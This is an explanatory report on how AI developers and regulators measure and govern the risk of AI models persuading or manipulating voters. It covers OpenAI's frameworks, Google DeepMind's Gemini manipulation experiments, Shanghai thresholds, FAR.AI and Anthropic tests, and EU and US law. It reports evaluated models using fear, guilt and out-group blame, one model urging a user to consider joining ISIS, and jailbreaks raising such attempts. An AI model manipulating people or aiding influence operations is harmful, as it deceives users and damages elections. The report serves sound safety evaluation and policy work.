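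OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded the risk from its models in four categories: persuasion, hacking, biological and other weapons, and the ability to act on their own. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower. OpenAI's o1 model received a medium grade for persuasion, the highest that allowed a release.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds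 of billions of dollars. To get its own thresholds, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it poses need solutions from society as a whole.

A manipulated election almost automatically fails the severity test, because nobody can count its damage in deaths or dollars. It does better on the last criterion, since courts rarely overturn a certified result. Whether the risk is new is debatable. AI can now out-argue champion debaters in text conversations, which no tool could do in 2021, but campaigns could already change opinions with advertisements, perhaps more cheaply. OpenAI's decision is therefore defensible given the effects measured so far. It is weaker as a plan for future models, because a company that stops tracking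 an ability may not notice when it grows.

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a question for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company's framework no longer required safety tests of models after customized training. This change also bears on persuasion, because in the levers study, training after the initial stage affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did.

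Manipulation returned to OpenAI's public documents in May 2026, when the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed "harmful manipulation", including election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. The framework describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for hacking and for biological and other weapons. It also has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

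The new document didn't replace the old one, which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical level for hacking.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. In the wording quoted by Winsome Marketing, a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The definition gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe".

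*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the experiments that Google DeepMind developed to test for this. The nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people and covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated it again. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements.

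About a third of participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques on half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

The next table shows the results for public policy, as percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started out against the side the cards or chatbot favoured. "Strengthened their view" covers everyone else, and means that they moved at least halfway to full agreement with that side.

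| Outcome | One-sided cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Donations were the only outcome for which the difference between Gemini and the cards could be due to chance. The differences understate Gemini's full effect because the cards were also persuasive. They measure what a chatbot adds beyond the effect of one-sided text, which is useful for a threshold concerned with new risks. But they are not comparable with the effects found in most of the experiments described so far, where the control group got no persuasive message.

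Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which can look larger than the underlying change. With the cards, 174 people changed sides and 379 did not, so the odds of changing sides were 174/379 = 0.46. With Gemini's hidden goal, 232 changed sides and 276 did not, so the odds were 232/276 = 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84/0.46, or about 1.8, but the share of people who changed sides was only about 1.5 times as high (46% compared with 31%).

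Gemini's advantage depended heavily on the subject. In finance, the odds ratio for changing sides was 3.1 without instructions to manipulate and 3.4 with them. In health, the corresponding ratios were 0.8 and 1.4, and only the second clearly differed from no advantage. The advantage was smaller in health partly because the health cards, written as customer reviews, worked unusually well and changed 46% of people's preferences on their own. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. A developer would have greatly overestimated Gemini's advantage on political questions by testing only financial advice, and underestimated it by testing only health.

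Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to sign petitions and donate money on policy questions, even though their existing views strengthened less often. But this comparison combined people who had read cards with people who had talked to Gemini, so it shows that the populations respond differently to persuasion in general and doesn't establish that AI has a greater advantage in one country than in another.

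### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

The same experiments distinguished efficacy (how well a model's influence works) from propensity (how often the model uses manipulative methods). To measure propensity, another language model checked Gemini's policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and blaming an out-group. The checking model found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a hidden goal.

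On public policy, the version of Gemini that used more than three times as much manipulation got almost the same results as the other version, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures. Opinions changed less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, since Gemini may have turned to fear when a person was already resisting.

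Counts of the techniques in a model's transcripts are only weakly linked to the model's effect on people. This is inconvenient for developers, because counting techniques is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that the counts might predict the effect. Their results suggest that a developer needs both kinds of test, and that a model can be dangerous without using any of the eight techniques.

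The counts are also uncertain, because the checking model agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases, though it was right 95% of the time on clear examples. When the researchers replaced participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative techniques more than doubled, to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% with only a hidden goal. When they told Gemini only to help a simulated person decide, the share was 1.9%. A propensity score therefore depends heavily on the model's instructions and on whether the participants are real or simulated.

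Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover single conversations without real harm and do not test models as tools for producing propaganda. They do not estimate how many people would meet a manipulative chatbot in ordinary life.

### The 60% line in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has the most precise threshold. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models routinely, must add safeguards to yellow-zone models and control their release, and must suspend development or release of red-zone models. For persuasion, the laboratory suggested starting the yellow zone at a 60% success rate.

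To test models against this line, the researchers had 8,913 people discuss topics such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars with a chatbot that argued against their initial view while posing as a helpful assistant. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The measure is simple:

**success rate = conversations that moved the person towards the chatbot's side ÷ all conversations**

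A move from 2 to 3 counts as much as a move from 2 to 9. The rates ranged from 41.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model above the threshold.

The success rate also leaves out people who move the other way. About 15% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 pushed people further from the chatbot's side, compared with about 28% for Qwen. Subtracting these from the success rates leaves a net figure of about 48% for Claude and 13% for Qwen. Claude's success rate is about one and a half times Qwen's, but its net figure is nearly four times as high. Without a control group, even the net figure includes changes that would have happened anyway. If 60% of people changed their rating slightly whenever they were asked twice, half of them in each direction, a chatbot that persuaded nobody would have a success rate of 30%. The rate would be higher still if extreme first answers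 also drifted towards the middle, as they tend to.

In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported higher success rates, from 82.2% to 98.8%, for ten newer models. The listener in these tests was another language model, and the earlier report had found that models are much easier to persuade than people, so the higher rates do not show that AI had become almost irresistible to people within a few months. In the earlier report, GPT-4o persuaded a model 89.5% of the time and people 43.5% of the time. It ranked second at persuading the model but eighth of nine at persuading people.

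The newer scores are of little use for judging the risk to voters. If all ten models are far above the threshold, the test no longer separates the more dangerous models from the less dangerous. The ranking also depends on the task. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate in the test that produced the range of 82% to 99%, but the highest, 94.4%, in a second test, in which the listening model voted for or against a proposal.

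Liu and colleagues also found that training the listening model to hold its position cut the average shift in one small model's opinions by 62%. The training could be valuable if AI agents start negotiating or making decisions for people, but it would not protect human voters.

The laboratory treated the 60% line as a preliminary warning and said that it could not test for the red zone of mass manipulation with single short conversations. It has since revised the framework on which it based the line. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites version 2.0, which the laboratory published with the research group Concordia AI in July 2026.

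### Willingness to help with harmful persuasion

A highly persuasive model is less useful to a propagandist if it refuses to help. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models comply with requests to persuade. The evaluation, developed at the research organization FAR.AI, covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. The researchers instructed each model to persuade a user, played by another model, to accept a claim that the user strongly rejected. A third model then judged whether each reply attempted to persuade, whether or not it succeeded.

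Many leading models frequently tried to persuade users of harmful claims, including on subjects where they would refuse a direct request for help. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a user should consider joining the terrorist group ISIS. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, made such attempts more common.

Running this test on real people would be unethical. Using a simulated listener is less of a weakness here than in a test of whether persuasion succeeds, because the result doesn't depend on whether the listener is persuaded. The listener's replies can still affect how the model behaves, as the Google DeepMind results suggest. The test measures whether a model tries to persuade when told to, so a model that fails it may never try to manipulate anyone without being told to.

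Anthropic runs similar checks for elections. Its usage policy forbids deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, and misleading information about voting. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election requests in a test, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

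The longer conversations are the more realistic test because a propagandist can split a campaign into requests that each look innocent. They can also try repeatedly. If a model responds wrongly 6% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is about 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch some of the attempts that get through.

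Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The test measures whether a model can do the work of someone operating covert accounts, but not whether any real person would see the posts. Anthropic's announcement gives no score at which the company would delay a release.

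### European and American rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It may be hard to show that the ban covers a chatbot that tricks a voter into switching candidates, because the voter loses no money and suffers no injury. The researchers used a broader definition in their experiments, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

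The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Tools that only help organize a campaign are exempt if voters never see their output. A campaign chatbot that tries to persuade voters by text would probably fall under this rule. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about their ballots probably would not, because its provider does not intend it to influence votes. A chatbot with secret political instructions would formally qualify, but regulators could enforce the rule only if someone discovered the instructions.

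Under the Act, the duties for such high-risk systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Separate duties under the Act began to apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them, and lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. The code largely lets companies set the level of risk they would accept. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework partly to comply with the code, which helps explain why manipulation reappeared there a year after the company removed persuasion from its own list.

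The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services could harm elections or public debate, and to take steps to reduce the risk. The duty applies only to services that the Commission has formally designated. This kind of assessment works well for the threat of covert accounts because platforms have data on who saw which posts. An equivalent assessment for a chatbot would have to cover how often users discuss elections and whether the chatbot's answers change their views.

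American rules address the problem less directly. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its compliance document for California's law on advanced AI. The severe harms it covers include incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but election interference would rarely reach either figure. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the existing law on automated calls, which generally requires the recipient's consent. That rule limits how many people a caller can reach, regardless of how persuasive the voice is.

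### Ability without exposure

Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory recruited people to talk with a chatbot and measured the effect per conversation. FAR.AI and Anthropic simulated the conversations and measured whether a model would cooperate with someone who wanted that effect. None of these developers' tests estimates how many voters a persuasive chatbot would reach.

OpenAI's monitoring comes closer to measuring exposure, because the company's investigators look at how far an operation's content spread. But monitoring begins only after release, and it misses operations that run on other companies' models. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often people discuss elections with Claude, which are the best available data on exposure to a popular chatbot's political answers, but it has not announced a threshold based on them. Karnofsky's proposal is the only one of these schemes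 that would include the cost of finding an audience, because it measures changed views or votes per dollar.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. It also found that the use of AI for manipulation in the real world was documented but not yet widespread.

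Developers still have good reasons to test a model's persuasive ability first. Before release, the model has no users whose exposure they could measure, and they can most easily retrain it or hold it back. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back or see how people use it. Persuasive ability also matters whether the operator is a campaign, a foreign government or the developer itself. If a well-designed test found that a model could barely change anyone's mind, even a huge audience would be less worrying.

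Such a test is informative only if it shows what a determined opponent could get from the model. For hacking and biological weapons, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. A similar test of persuasion would need several prompts, long replies, and real listeners.

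A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Velez and colleagues ran both a survey experiment and a field experiment. One conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 in the survey experiment had about sixteen times as large an effect on opinions as eight weeks of hidden arguments had in the field experiment. A developer who used the survey result to estimate the danger of hidden persuasion would have overestimated it by the same factor.

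The threat can also grow while a model's score stays the same. The share of American conversations with Claude that were about elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day 2026, and a test of the model's ability before release could not have shown this. A developer could account for such changes by estimating exposure from how people used its previous model, then repeating the estimate after release and again shortly before each major election.
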